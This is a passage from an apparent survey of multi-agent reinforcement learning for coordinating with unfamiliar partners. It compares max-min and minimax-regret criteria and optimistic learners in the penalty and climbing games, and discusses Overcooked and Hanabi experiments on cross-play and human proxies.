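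Elsewhere the guarantee is informative, but it measures how much the agent can achieve without help. In the penalty game, the middle row has the best guarantee, where the partner can do little harm or good. A designer who used the guarantee to find an agent that works well with others would be selecting for independence.

One fix is to take the minimum over a limited set of partners that excludes the saboteur. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) require that, for each partner in the set, at least two of the agent's policies earn different rewards. (Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates an agent has never met.) This excludes the motionless partner in Forced Coordination, but not a partner so slow that even the best possible agent delivers only one soup with them. A max-min agent may then devote its training to securing that soup.

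The other repair changes what the agent minimises. Regret, when the agent faces an unknown partner, is the shortfall from the best response to that partner:

`regret(π, σ) = max_π′ r(π′, σ) − r(π, σ)`

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set of partners is smallest. Every policy earns 0 with the motionless saboteur, so regret with that partner is always 0. The saboteur therefore doesn't affect the choice, even if they stay in the set.

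Suppose an agent in a kitchen must choose between passing ingredients along a relay and cooking alone. Its partner may join the relay, ignore it, or block the serving hatch all day. The numbers are invented.

| | Joins the relay | Ignores it | Blocks the hatch | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Solo | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 140 |

When the set includes all three partners, max-min ranks the two plans equally, because each has a lowest reward of 0. Without the blocker, max-min picks solo, which guarantees 40, over the relay, which guarantees 20. Solo earns 20 more points than the relay with an unwilling partner but 140 fewer with a willing one. Minimax regret picks the relay with or without the blocker.

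Minimising the largest regret also has a drawback, because adding a plan the agent rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent could also take over the whole stove, earning 0 with the partner who joins the relay, 180 with the one who ignores it and 0 with the blocker. The best response to the second partner is now worth 180, so the relay's largest regret rises to 160, while solo cooking's stays at 140. The new plan's largest regret is 200. An agent that must settle on one plan therefore rejects the new plan but switches from the relay to solo cooking. Milnor's axiomatic comparison of decision rules included a condition against this kind of reversal.

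Villin et al. recommend maximising the worst-case reward when a result below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery, and minimising regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Minimising regret requires more computation, because it needs a best response to every partner. GOAT, a training method that researchers have tried with human partners, also uses regret.

### Training against the worst mixture of partners

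Villin and colleagues turned both criteria into training methods. They start with a fixed collection of partners and suppose that nature chooses how often the agent meets each one, either to minimise the agent's expected reward or to maximise its regret. The partners still have their own aims, but the game between the agent and nature is two-player and zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. A policy that solves this game has the best possible worst-case reward over the collection.

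Training alternates between raising the weight on partners with whom the agent is doing badly and improving the agent against the new mixture. The comparison methods were training with all the partners equally often, self-play, and training with the agent's own past versions.

The theory also covers new partners, provided each is close to one in the collection. If their action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in any situation, the guarantee falls by at most εT²M/2, where T is the number of steps and M is the largest reward per step. This bound is weak. The first experiment used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of up to 5 per round and test partners within an ε of 0.5, so the guarantee could fall by up to 0.5 × 9 × 5/2 = 11.25, when it was only 3 on the training partners.

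In the experiment, the max-min agent's guarantee didn't fall. Its lowest reward against 512 new partners was still 3.00, compared with 2.48 for the agent trained on an equal mixture and 0.86 for self-play. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a common-payoff game, since a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, but it shows clearly how the method behaves. A partner who always defects allows at most 1 point a round, and the max-min agent secured those 3 points by mostly defecting. Its training concentrated so heavily on that partner that it never learnt to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret on the new partners was 9.00, compared with 4.35 for the agent trained on regret.

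The second experiment used another version of Overcooked, again with 20 points per soup. The researchers trained ten partners in small groups, with different attitudes to risk and degrees of concern for the other player's reward. They trained a separate population in the same way for testing. The table gives the results with these test partners, averaged over two kitchens and three training runs.

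| Training method | Average reward | Reward with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal mixture of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Own past versions | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |
| Random actions | 32.2 | 0.0 | 445.0 |

With its worst new partner, the self-play agent earned the equivalent of a third of one soup. That is close to the worst outcome in the game, even though the partners were trying to cook. The two worst-case methods delivered about three soups with their worst new partners. The difference between those two methods is well within the variation across training runs.

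The max-min agent's guarantee was weaker with partners outside its training set. Its lowest reward fell by about 70 per cent, from 225.3 with the partners it had trained with to 66.0 with the new ones. A designer who had taken 225.3 as the minimum reward in deployment would have greatly overestimated it.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the worst-case criterion. Training on an equal mixture maximises the average over the training partners, so no other method could beat that average if training ran to completion. But the equal-mixture agent averaged 209.7 with those partners and the max-min agent 266.9, so the equal-mixture agent evidently hadn't reached its optimum in the 40 million steps allowed. An earlier workshop version of the study, *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, suggests that the shifting weights act like a curriculum and lead the agent to explore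 more. It also suggests that minimax regret came second because it relied on rough estimates of the best responses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of training partners matters, but weaker evidence that pessimism about them helps.

### Partners who adapt

An agent that plays repeatedly with the same partner might not need a guarantee fixed in advance. It could learn what the partner does and respond to that, although the partner may be learning too.

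*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) studies this problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who repeat the same small game forever. Alice knows the rewards but not how Bob chooses his actions. She wants her long-run average reward to match what she could have got by playing the best fixed action from the start, given how Bob would have reacted to it.

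Alice's first move can be an irreversible mistake if she doesn't know how Bob will respond. Suppose one possible Bob coordinates on her first option, but if she ever tries her second, he switches permanently to a safe action that gives both players less. Another possible Bob does the reverse, and Alice can't tell the two apart before she moves. In the paper's example, coordination gives a payoff of 2 and the safe action gives 1, so the best she can do is choose by tossing a coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5.

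Loftin and Oliehoek therefore rule such partners out. They assume that Bob is open-ended, meaning that whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to a fixed action for good, her long-run average will settle at a value that depends only on that action. No early mistake is then permanent. Even so, they prove that Alice can't succeed in general. The game they use is a larger version of the corridor, in which each player picks one of N actions, with N at least 3, and they receive 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob with whom she falls short of the best fixed action by an amount that can be brought as close as one likes to

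`½ · ((N − 2)/N)²`

This is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches ½ as N grows. Bob achieves it by continually lengthening the time Alice would have to stick to one action before his behaviour settled, so she never finds out what any action is worth in the long run.

Each algorithm has a Bob designed to defeat it, but no single Bob defeats every algorithm. The proof does not require Bob to care about the reward, so he resembles a milder version of the saboteur. He would cooperate with a sufficiently stubborn partner but evades the one he has.

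Some algorithms do succeed if there is a fixed limit on how long Alice needs to test an action, but some ordinary partners violate that assumption. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, a player responds to the frequencies of all the other's past actions. If Alice has played her first option 1,000 times, a Bob who learns this way needs more than 1,000 rounds of her second option before he follows her. After a shorter test, she would conclude that the second option is worthless, although in the long run it is as good as the first. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts rationally with respect to the shared goal, which again narrows the set of partners.

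### How many partners an agent can be ready for

Adding a partner to the set can't raise an agent's guarantee over that set, because the minimum is then taken over more cases. How much the guarantee falls depends on how much the partners' conventions conflict. Suppose an agent has to say the same word as its partner, with one attempt and no discussion, and for each of N words the set contains a partner who always says that word. The agent's probabilities for the N words add up to 1, so at least one word has a probability of 1/N or less, and the guarantee can't exceed 1/N. An agent that achieves this guarantee matches each partner with probability only 1/N, although it could match any one of them every time if it prepared for that partner alone.

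If the words are "heads" and "tails" and the partner is a person, the agent can probably match their word more than half the time by using what it knows about which word people tend to say. It has no such knowledge about an arbitrary partner. If the first attempt fails, a second helps if the partner repeats their word, because the agent can copy it. But if the partner also copies, they swap words and fail to match again.

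## Whether learning agents become max-max agents: experiments in small matrix games

An agent in self-play repeatedly adjusts its play based on the rewards it receives, without being told to pick the action with the highest possible payoff. It may or may not end up with this max-max policy. Researchers have tested this mostly in small games like the penalty game, where the best outcome is easy to see in the payoff table.

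The simplest method they have tried is independent Q-learning. The agent keeps one number, Q(a), for each of its own actions and takes no account of the partner's. After playing a and receiving a reward r, it moves the number part of the way towards r:

`Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ · (r − Q(a))`

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. Early on, the agent tries its actions almost at random, and later it mostly plays the one with the highest Q(a). Q(a) is a running average, so it mixes rounds in which the partner played the matching action with rounds in which the partner was only experimenting.

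### Why averaging favours the safe action

Suppose the partner in the penalty game still picks its column at random. An outer row then averages (10 + k)/3 and the middle row averages 2/3, so the middle row looks better when k is below −8. Both agents drift towards their middle actions, which together earn them 2 a round instead of 10.

This is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016) define it in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* as players coming to prefer a worse equilibrium because each player's action in it does better against arbitrary moves by the other. They add that it needs at least three actions per player. With only two, a mismatch penalty counts equally against both actions, as it did in the game with payoffs K and −P.

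Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three equilibria. Two players each receive 10 if both choose action 0, 6 if both choose action 1 and 4 if both choose action 2. They each lose 20 if one chooses 0 and the other 1, and every other mismatch gives 0. Against a partner who explores at random, actions 0, 1 and 2 average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Two independent learners therefore settle on action 2, the worst of the three equilibria, and neither can improve on 4 by switching alone.

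Like the middle row in the penalty game, action 2 is also the max-min choice among the single actions, since its worst outcome is 0 and the others can lead to a loss of 20. So an agent that averages its payoffs over the actions of a partner that makes mistakes can end up playing the max-min action, even though it wasn't designed to be cautious.

### The experiments of 1998

Claus and Boutilier began with an easier game, in which two players earn 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Pairs of independent learners coordinated within about 50 rounds. They reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials.

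The penalty game was harder. Averaged over 100 trials, the likelihood of reaching one of the cells worth 10 fell as the penalty grew, and at k = −100 the agents were almost certain to settle in the centre. The plotted results are for joint-action learners, which see the partner's moves, keep a separate value for every cell of the table and track how often the partner has used each column. Independent learners showed a similar pattern. The extra information helped little because a joint-action learner, even with separate values for the two cells worth 10, still scores a row by weighting its cells by the partner's past frequencies. That gives roughly the average an independent learner would have found.

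Such an agent could in principle lead its partner out of the centre. Suppose the column player has played column 2 for 500 rounds and now switches to column 1. While the partner stays in row 2, each round earns 2 points less than before. A partner who responds to the observed frequencies of past moves, and has never seen column 3, moves to row 1 once column 1 makes up more than a sixth of the record, which takes just over 100 rounds. By then the column player has lost about 200 points, which it recovers in another 25 rounds or so. Claus and Boutilier considered deliberate moves of this kind, but their standard learners leave an equilibrium only by accidental exploration, which becomes rarer as training goes on.

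Their second test, the climbing game, has a single best cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

Column 3 also has the best average for the column player, so both agents start by playing 3 and get 5. That cell isn't an equilibrium, because row 2 yields 6 against column 3. The row player discovers this and switches to row 2, and the column player then discovers that column 2 yields 7 and switches too. They stay there because a player who tries row 1 or column 1 alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier argue that, with suitably decreasing exploration, both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium with probability 1, though not necessarily to the best one.

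How often learners miss the best cell depends heavily on how they explore. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) tuned the exploration schedule for each method and game, and plain Q-learning then reached a cell worth 10 in 97 per cent of 500 trials with k at −100. If the partner usually plays column 1 but plays each of the other columns with probability e, row 1 averages 10(1 − 2e) + ke and row 2 averages 2e, so row 1 is better as long as e is below 10/(22 − k), or about 8 per cent at k = −100. This suggests that the learners succeed when exploration drops below that level while both happen to favour the same corner, because averaging then leads them to 10. But Matignon and colleagues also found that changing one setting could turn success into failure, and in the climbing game their best schedule succeeded in only 16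 per cent of trials.

Independent Q-learning therefore follows the expected-value rule from the tree game rather than the max-max rule, with the training partner's exploration acting as the error rate. But once exploration has faded and a pair has settled on the best cell, each agent plays exactly as a max-max agent would, and its partner no longer makes the mistakes that might have taught it to play differently.

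### Scoring actions by their best case

Claus and Boutilier also tried agents with built-in optimism. Each agent scores every action by its best case and tends to choose those with high scores, which is max-max with some exploration added.

With k at −10, the rule did poorly because the agents had no way to break the tie between the two outer rows. Weighting each score by the agent's estimate of the chance of a match fixed this. If the partner has played column 1 in 60 per cent of rounds and column 3 in the rest, row 1 scores 6 and row 3 scores 4, so the agent picks row 1, which matches the partner's more frequent choice. Agents using the weighted rule reached a cell worth 10 every time. A third rule, which gave equal weight to the best case and the ordinary average, also did so every time and lost less before getting there. These were preliminary runs of about 60 rounds at one mild penalty.

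The weighted rule still differs greatly from expected value because it omits the penalty. It assigns 10/3 to an outer row and 2/3 to the middle row against a partner believed to choose at random, whatever the value of k.

Independent learners can't see the partner's moves, so they can't estimate the chance of a match. Lauer and Riedmiller's *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2000) presents a method that doesn't need this estimate. After playing action a and receiving reward r, the agent raises Q(a) to r only if r is higher. Low rewards caused by the partner's mistakes therefore have no lasting effect, and after enough exploration Q(a) equals the best entry in the row, which is the max-max score.

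The method also needs to break ties, which it does by keeping the action that reached the highest number first. An agent switches only when another action's number is higher. Suppose a pair's first 10 in the penalty game comes from row 3 and column 3. Both agents' numbers for those actions rise to 10 in the same round, so both agents adopt them. When row 1 and column 1 later give 10 as well, the numbers are only tied, so neither agent switches. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds an optimal joint policy when rewards are deterministic.

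The optimistic agent does poorly when rewards are random. In one version of the climbing game, the cell at row 2 and column 2 pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is still 7. The agent remembers the 14 and prefers it to a certain 11. Its update can't distinguish a bad reward caused by the partner from one caused by chance. In trials by Matignon and colleagues, the agent's success rate fell from 100 per cent in the ordinary climbing game to 7 per cent in this one.

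### Partial optimism

Later methods ignore low rewards only partly. Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a large learning rate for increases and a smaller one for decreases. Let w be the smaller rate divided by the larger. The estimate for a cell that gives 14 or 0 settles at 14/(1 + w), so w must be above 3/11, about 0.27, for the agent to rank that cell below a certain 11. But against a partner who explores at random, the estimate for row 1 of the climbing game settles at (11 − 30w)/(1 + 2w) and that for row 3 at 5/(1 + 2w), so row 1 ranks higher only if w is below 0.2. No fixed ratio satisfies both conditions. Hysteretic learners still reached the best cell in 82 per cent of trials with the random cell, probably because exploration declined after both had found the 11 and they stopped revisiting the random cell.

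Lenient learners ignore some low rewards, because a teammate's mismatched action may have caused them (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008, *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*). They ignore fewer of these rewards as they learn. In Wei and Luke's version, with its default settings, an agent counts a disappointing reward about 2 per cent of the time at first and about 95 per cent of the time once it has chosen the action that produced it 1,000 times, so it starts close to max-max and ends close to averaging all its rewards.

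In *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) kept the ordinary average but added a bonus when choosing actions, proportional to an action's highest reward times how often that reward has occurred. When the partner matches, a sure 11 contributes 11 to the bonus and the 14-or-0 cell contributes only 7, so the agent correctly prefers the sure 11. But if every cell is random and the best one gives 10 or 12, that cell contributes only 6, and the agent again prefers the 14-or-0 cell. Matignon and colleagues' revised version uses the same frequency to set a value between the average and the highest reward. It values the 10-or-12 cell at 11.5 and the 14-or-0 cell at 10.5, which is the right order.

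The table gives the percentage of trials in which each method reached a best cell in Matignon and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, one random cell | Climbing, all cells random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic update | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Frequency-weighted, revised | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

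Agents that use neural networks had the same problem. Many of them learn by policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, removed the second effect. Over 25 rounds of the penalty game, with k anywhere from −25 to −100, their agents earned 250 points, or 10 a round. Three strong existing methods earned 50, or 2 a round, so they had settled in the centre. In the climbing game, Zhao and colleagues' agents scored 275 and the existing methods scored 150 to 175. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could still fail when random rewards are misleading.

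In tests of hysteretic learning with neural networks in Overcooked, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst play. In a long task, each estimate builds on estimates of later steps, so overestimates accumulate.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put averaging and max-max on one scale. One of their measures scores an action as

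`(1/β) · log(average of e^(β · reward))`

where the average runs over the partner's moves. As β approaches 0 the score becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the best case. In the penalty game with k at −100 and a random partner, an outer row averages −30, but at β = 0.1 its score is about 2.1, compared with 0.7 for the middle row. Making the penalty a million would hardly change the 2.1. Quite a small amount of optimism is therefore enough to make an agent almost blind to how bad the worst case is. Zhang and colleagues report more reliable coordination than either averaging learners or earlier optimistic methods achieved.

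Researchers still use the 1998 games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes both among its tests. *QSIM* (2026) uses a rearranged climbing game and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer equilibria.

### Partners from outside the training run

All the success rates above describe agents playing with the partner they learnt beside, usually one running the same algorithm. *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005) paired different algorithms, which still learnt together. In the climbing game with one random cell, two lenient learners found the best cell in 998 of 1,000 runs, and two plain Q-learners in about 469. A lenient learner paired with a plain one found it in an average of 0.8 runs per 1,000. The plain learner quickly gave up on its first two actions, and when no match came, the lenient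 learner eventually joined it in the cell worth 5. Paired with a frequency-weighted learner, the plain learner reached the best cell in 998 of 1,000 runs, but when every cell was random, it did worse with that partner than with another plain learner.

Those failures lost little payoff because both agents could still adjust, which agents with fixed policies can't do. Suppose optimistic training in the penalty game ends in each of the two good corners half the time, as in the simple matching game of 1998, and an agent from one run is paired with an agent from another. With k at −100, their total payoff over 25 rounds averages −1,125, no better than if they picked corners by coin toss. Agents that settled in the centre would earn 50 with each other, even if they came from different runs. The optimistic agents do better on average only if more than about 93 per cent of pairings are between agents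 that settled in the same corner.

The climbing game has one best cell, so agents from separate successful runs would choose matching actions. The danger is a partner whose training failed. An agent that always plays row 1 loses 30 points a round with a partner that settled on column 2, or 750 over 25 rounds, although their training scores were 275 and 175. Optimism helps two agents that train together find the optimum, but it leaves each more vulnerable to a partner that didn't find it. None of these experiments measured that vulnerability, and the experimenters chose the penalties, so the results don't show how large the loss would be in an ordinary task.

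Some evidence suggests that caution helps an agent with unfamiliar partners. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) paired agents trained by different methods in a game modelled on Overcooked. It reports that the cautious agent, at moderate levels of risk aversion, earned two to three times as much as a partner trained to play a Nash equilibrium. The players have separate rewards, however, so this result does not show that caution made the pair do better.

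## Experiments with simulated partners: how large the loss is and what causes it

Many researchers have used Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of Overcooked to measure how much a mismatched partner reduces performance in a more ordinary task.

Two cooks share a kitchen drawn on a grid. At each time step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with the object in front of it. The pair must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. There are five kitchens:

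- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook shorter routes for different jobs, so the pair does best if they divide the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where cooks who go round in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination keeps the cooks apart, and neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. Passing onions over the counter saves time, but this is less obvious than carrying them round.

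### Partners that imitate people

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online. After they discarded incomplete and very poor games, 12 to 17 games per kitchen remained, each about 1,200 time steps long. They divided the games at random into two sets and trained an imitation program on each by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the action a person would take in a given situation. They used one program as the training partner for a "human-aware" agent and the other, the proxy human, only as a test partner, so the agent had not played with the proxy before the test.

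Most of the imitation programs, when playing with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The programs sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them act at random after three time steps in the same position.

The researchers trained five agents by each learning method, and the proxy human played 100 games with each agent. Besides the human-aware agent, they tested self-play agents and agents from population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and an altered copy of the best one periodically replaces the worst. Both kinds did very well with the partners they had trained with. With the proxy human, they struggled to match even an imitation program that had only learnt to copy people's moves, and the human-aware agent did better than both kinds.

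In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents in each of the same kitchens and had every pair play 500 games. The partners were other self-play agents instead of proxy humans.

| Kitchen | Score with own training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 |
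| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 |

With a new partner, these agents lost almost nothing in the first two kitchens, but about five soups per game in Counter Circuit. Some pairs did much worse than average. In Forced Coordination, some delivered fewer than one soup per game on average, so the vulnerability of the agents in those pairs was roughly 180 points or more, out of a possible 199.

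*PopGen* (2026) tested a self-play agent with four simpler partners, each of which does only part of the job. With three of them, the pair delivered no soup, the worst possible outcome in Overcooked. When the partner filled the pot but didn't start it, the agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game and never started the pot itself. With either of two partners that served soup but never fetched onions, the agent did almost nothing.

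### Weak partner or wrong expectation?

A low score with the proxy human doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is at fault, because a clumsy partner would hold back any teammate. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the proxy human. The score of this agent, which they call the "gold standard", estimates what the best possible partner could achieve with the proxy. It splits the agent's loss into two parts:

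`total loss = (score with itself − gold standard) + (gold standard − score with proxy)`

In an invented example, a self-play agent scores 200 with itself and 80 with the proxy, and the gold standard is 150. Of the 120 points lost, 50 come from the proxy's weakness and 70 from the agent's failure to respond well to the proxy. The 70 points are an estimate of the agent's regret with that partner.

The gold standard was lower than the self-play agents' scores with themselves, so the proxy's weakness accounts for some of the loss. But when paired with the proxy, the self-play agents scored well below the gold standard. The human-aware agent came closer, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the inaccuracy of its training partner.

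The split is only approximate, because the gold-standard agent was also trained imperfectly. If a better agent could have scored 170 in the invented example, the wrong expectation would account for a loss of 90 points instead of 70. The limits of training were clear in one version of Asymmetric Advantages, where a team that included the proxy outscored a team of two trained agents, probably because the proxy's role was hard to learn by trial and error.

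### The planner that expects perfection

The replanning joint planner is the purest max-max agent in these experiments. It computes its moves instead of learning them, so unfamiliar situations can't impair its play. Planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two kitchens. Two planners together did better than two self-play agents, but a planner paired with the proxy human scored far below a planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act. Much of the drop seemed to occur because the planner expected its partner to waste no steps, and the proxy was much slower.

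This is good evidence that expecting a flawless partner in itself reduces the payoff. However, it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the partner's errors, since a partner who chooses a different but equally good plan will also depart from the planner's forecast.

A planner with a model of its partner can do even worse if the model is wrong. Carroll and colleagues also gave a planner the human-aware agent's training partner as its model, then tested it with the proxy human. The pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To make the planning feasible, the researchers had both the training partner and the proxy always choose their most likely action. If the planner waited for a move that the proxy wasn't going to make, nothing in the kitchen would change, and both would presumably do the same at the next step.

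The human-aware agent did well with the proxy even though it had learnt from an equally inaccurate model. Its training partner varied its actions, which probably gave the agent practice in a wider range of situations. The planner's failure is therefore a reason not to treat a model of a person as exact, but a rough model can still be useful.

### Competent partners with different codes

Hanabi shows more clearly what happens when both partners are competent. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum score of 25. The game ends early if they play three wrong cards. A pair that trains together can also use hints as a code. For example, one self-play agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run understood this as "play your second card".

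Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to prevent such codes from forming. They illustrated it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. A max-max agent never chooses the tenth lever. But two agents that independently settled on one of the other nine will match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Max-min doesn't help an agent that must pick a single lever, because every lever has a worst case of 0. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

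Other-Play finds this answer by training an agent with a partner whose labels change at random:

`choose π to maximise the average over φ of r(π, φ(π))`

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. If an agent prefers one of these levers, relabelling spreads its partner's choice evenly over all nine, so the lever is worth only 1/9. Relabelling never affects the tenth lever, so it is still worth 0.9.

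In Hanabi, the relabellings are permutations of the colours. During training, each agent sees the colours through its own random permutation, so a code that gives "blue" a special meaning doesn't work. Hu and colleagues added these permutations to SAD, a strong self-play method, and trained 12 agents with each version, using four types of neural network. One version also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card was playable.

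| Training method | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents lost almost 90 per cent of their score when they switched partners, although each could earn about 24 points with the partner it trained with. Agents with both additions recovered most of this loss and scored no lower in self-play. Other-Play can't remove every code, because some don't depend on which colour is which. One agent learnt to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but only 17.36 with agents from other training runs.

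A simpler method has since done better. Many learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small reward for varying one's actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 in ordinary self-play (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). In two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45. With four players, it rose from 0.31, nearly the worst possible score, to 24.10. After training, the agents always took their most likely action, so the added randomness barely lowered their scores.

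The bonus probably works in several ways. It makes the training partner less reliable, so agents gain less from elaborate codes, and it takes agents into situations they would otherwise miss. We therefore can't tell from the method's success which cause of failure matters most.

Too much randomness can also make an agent too cautious. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, show Bob the animal for a deduction, or end the game for 1 point. Pairs that rely on the light earn 10 in self-play and −10 with a partner who learnt the opposite code. When showing the animal deducts 3 points, agents with a strong entropy bonus learn to do so and earn 7 with any partner from a similar run. When it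 deducts 8, they end the game for 1 point although showing the animal would earn 2, because during training Bob still guesses wrong too often to make the deduction worthwhile.

Agents can score well in cross-play with others trained by the same method and still do poorly with different partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired proxy humans, based on more than 147,000 Hanabi games, with agents trained using a high entropy bonus. The agents scored 24.43 with one another but only 11.64 with the proxies. Ordinary self-play agents scored 15.63 with one another and 13.60 with the proxies, so the large gain in cross-play brought no benefit with human-like partners.

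Cross-play is more informative about agents from separate teams that use the same method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the code behind Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.85 with agents from different versions of the code and 4.89 with agents from the same version.

### Situations the agent has never practised

An agent may also fail because its partner leads it into a state it has not encountered before. In the tree game, the human's bad reply if the agent went left did not affect the payoff as long as the agent went right. A self-play agent can have many such untested replies, and two agents with the same overall plan may expose them just by moving at different times.

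Gessler and colleagues use another version of the cat-and-dog game to separate this from a clash of codes. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can work out the answer whichever button she presses. But a Bob trained in self-play has seen only the bulbs his own Alice used, and he fails with a new partner. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with all the Alices.

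The same weakness is easy to provoke in Overcooked. When a person put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, agents trained by Carroll and colleagues sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes tests that present agents with unusual situations or partners where the right response is unambiguous. No agent passed more than 65 per cent of the tests.

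Carroll and colleagues had anticipated this explanation but thought it unlikely, because agents from population-based training, which should have been more robust, did poorly, and so did the planner, which could handle any situation. The argument from population-based training is fairly weak, since a population of three, in which copies of the best agent replace the worst, may not offer much variety. Carroll and colleagues conceded that training in a sufficiently wide range of situations might recover most of the loss, and suggested training one agent to play in arbitrary kitchens.

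Gessler and colleagues tested the general idea without changing the kitchens. They had all pairs of agents play together, saved every tenth situation, and started later training games from randomly chosen saved situations. Each agent still trained only with itself. Cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, and no pair failed completely any more.

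They conclude that limited experience explains most of the loss in Overcooked. This explanation fits the results in Forced Coordination well, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank by 87 per cent. In Coordination Ring, the gap shrank by only 40 per cent, partly because the agents had also become better in self-play. The cooks there still have to agree on a direction, so clashing conventions may cause some of the remaining gap. The agents also drew their starting situations from games with one another, which may have given them indirect experience of their future partners' habits.

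Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens and trained agents in self-play on a stream of them, leaving out the original five. In those five, their agents averaged about 131 points with partners from other training runs, and did better than agents trained there by other methods, including two designed for unfamiliar partners. One of these, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with a collection of self-play agents at different stages of learning. The other, E3T, adds randomness to the partner's moves and teaches the agent to predict them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained by these two methods scored 0.

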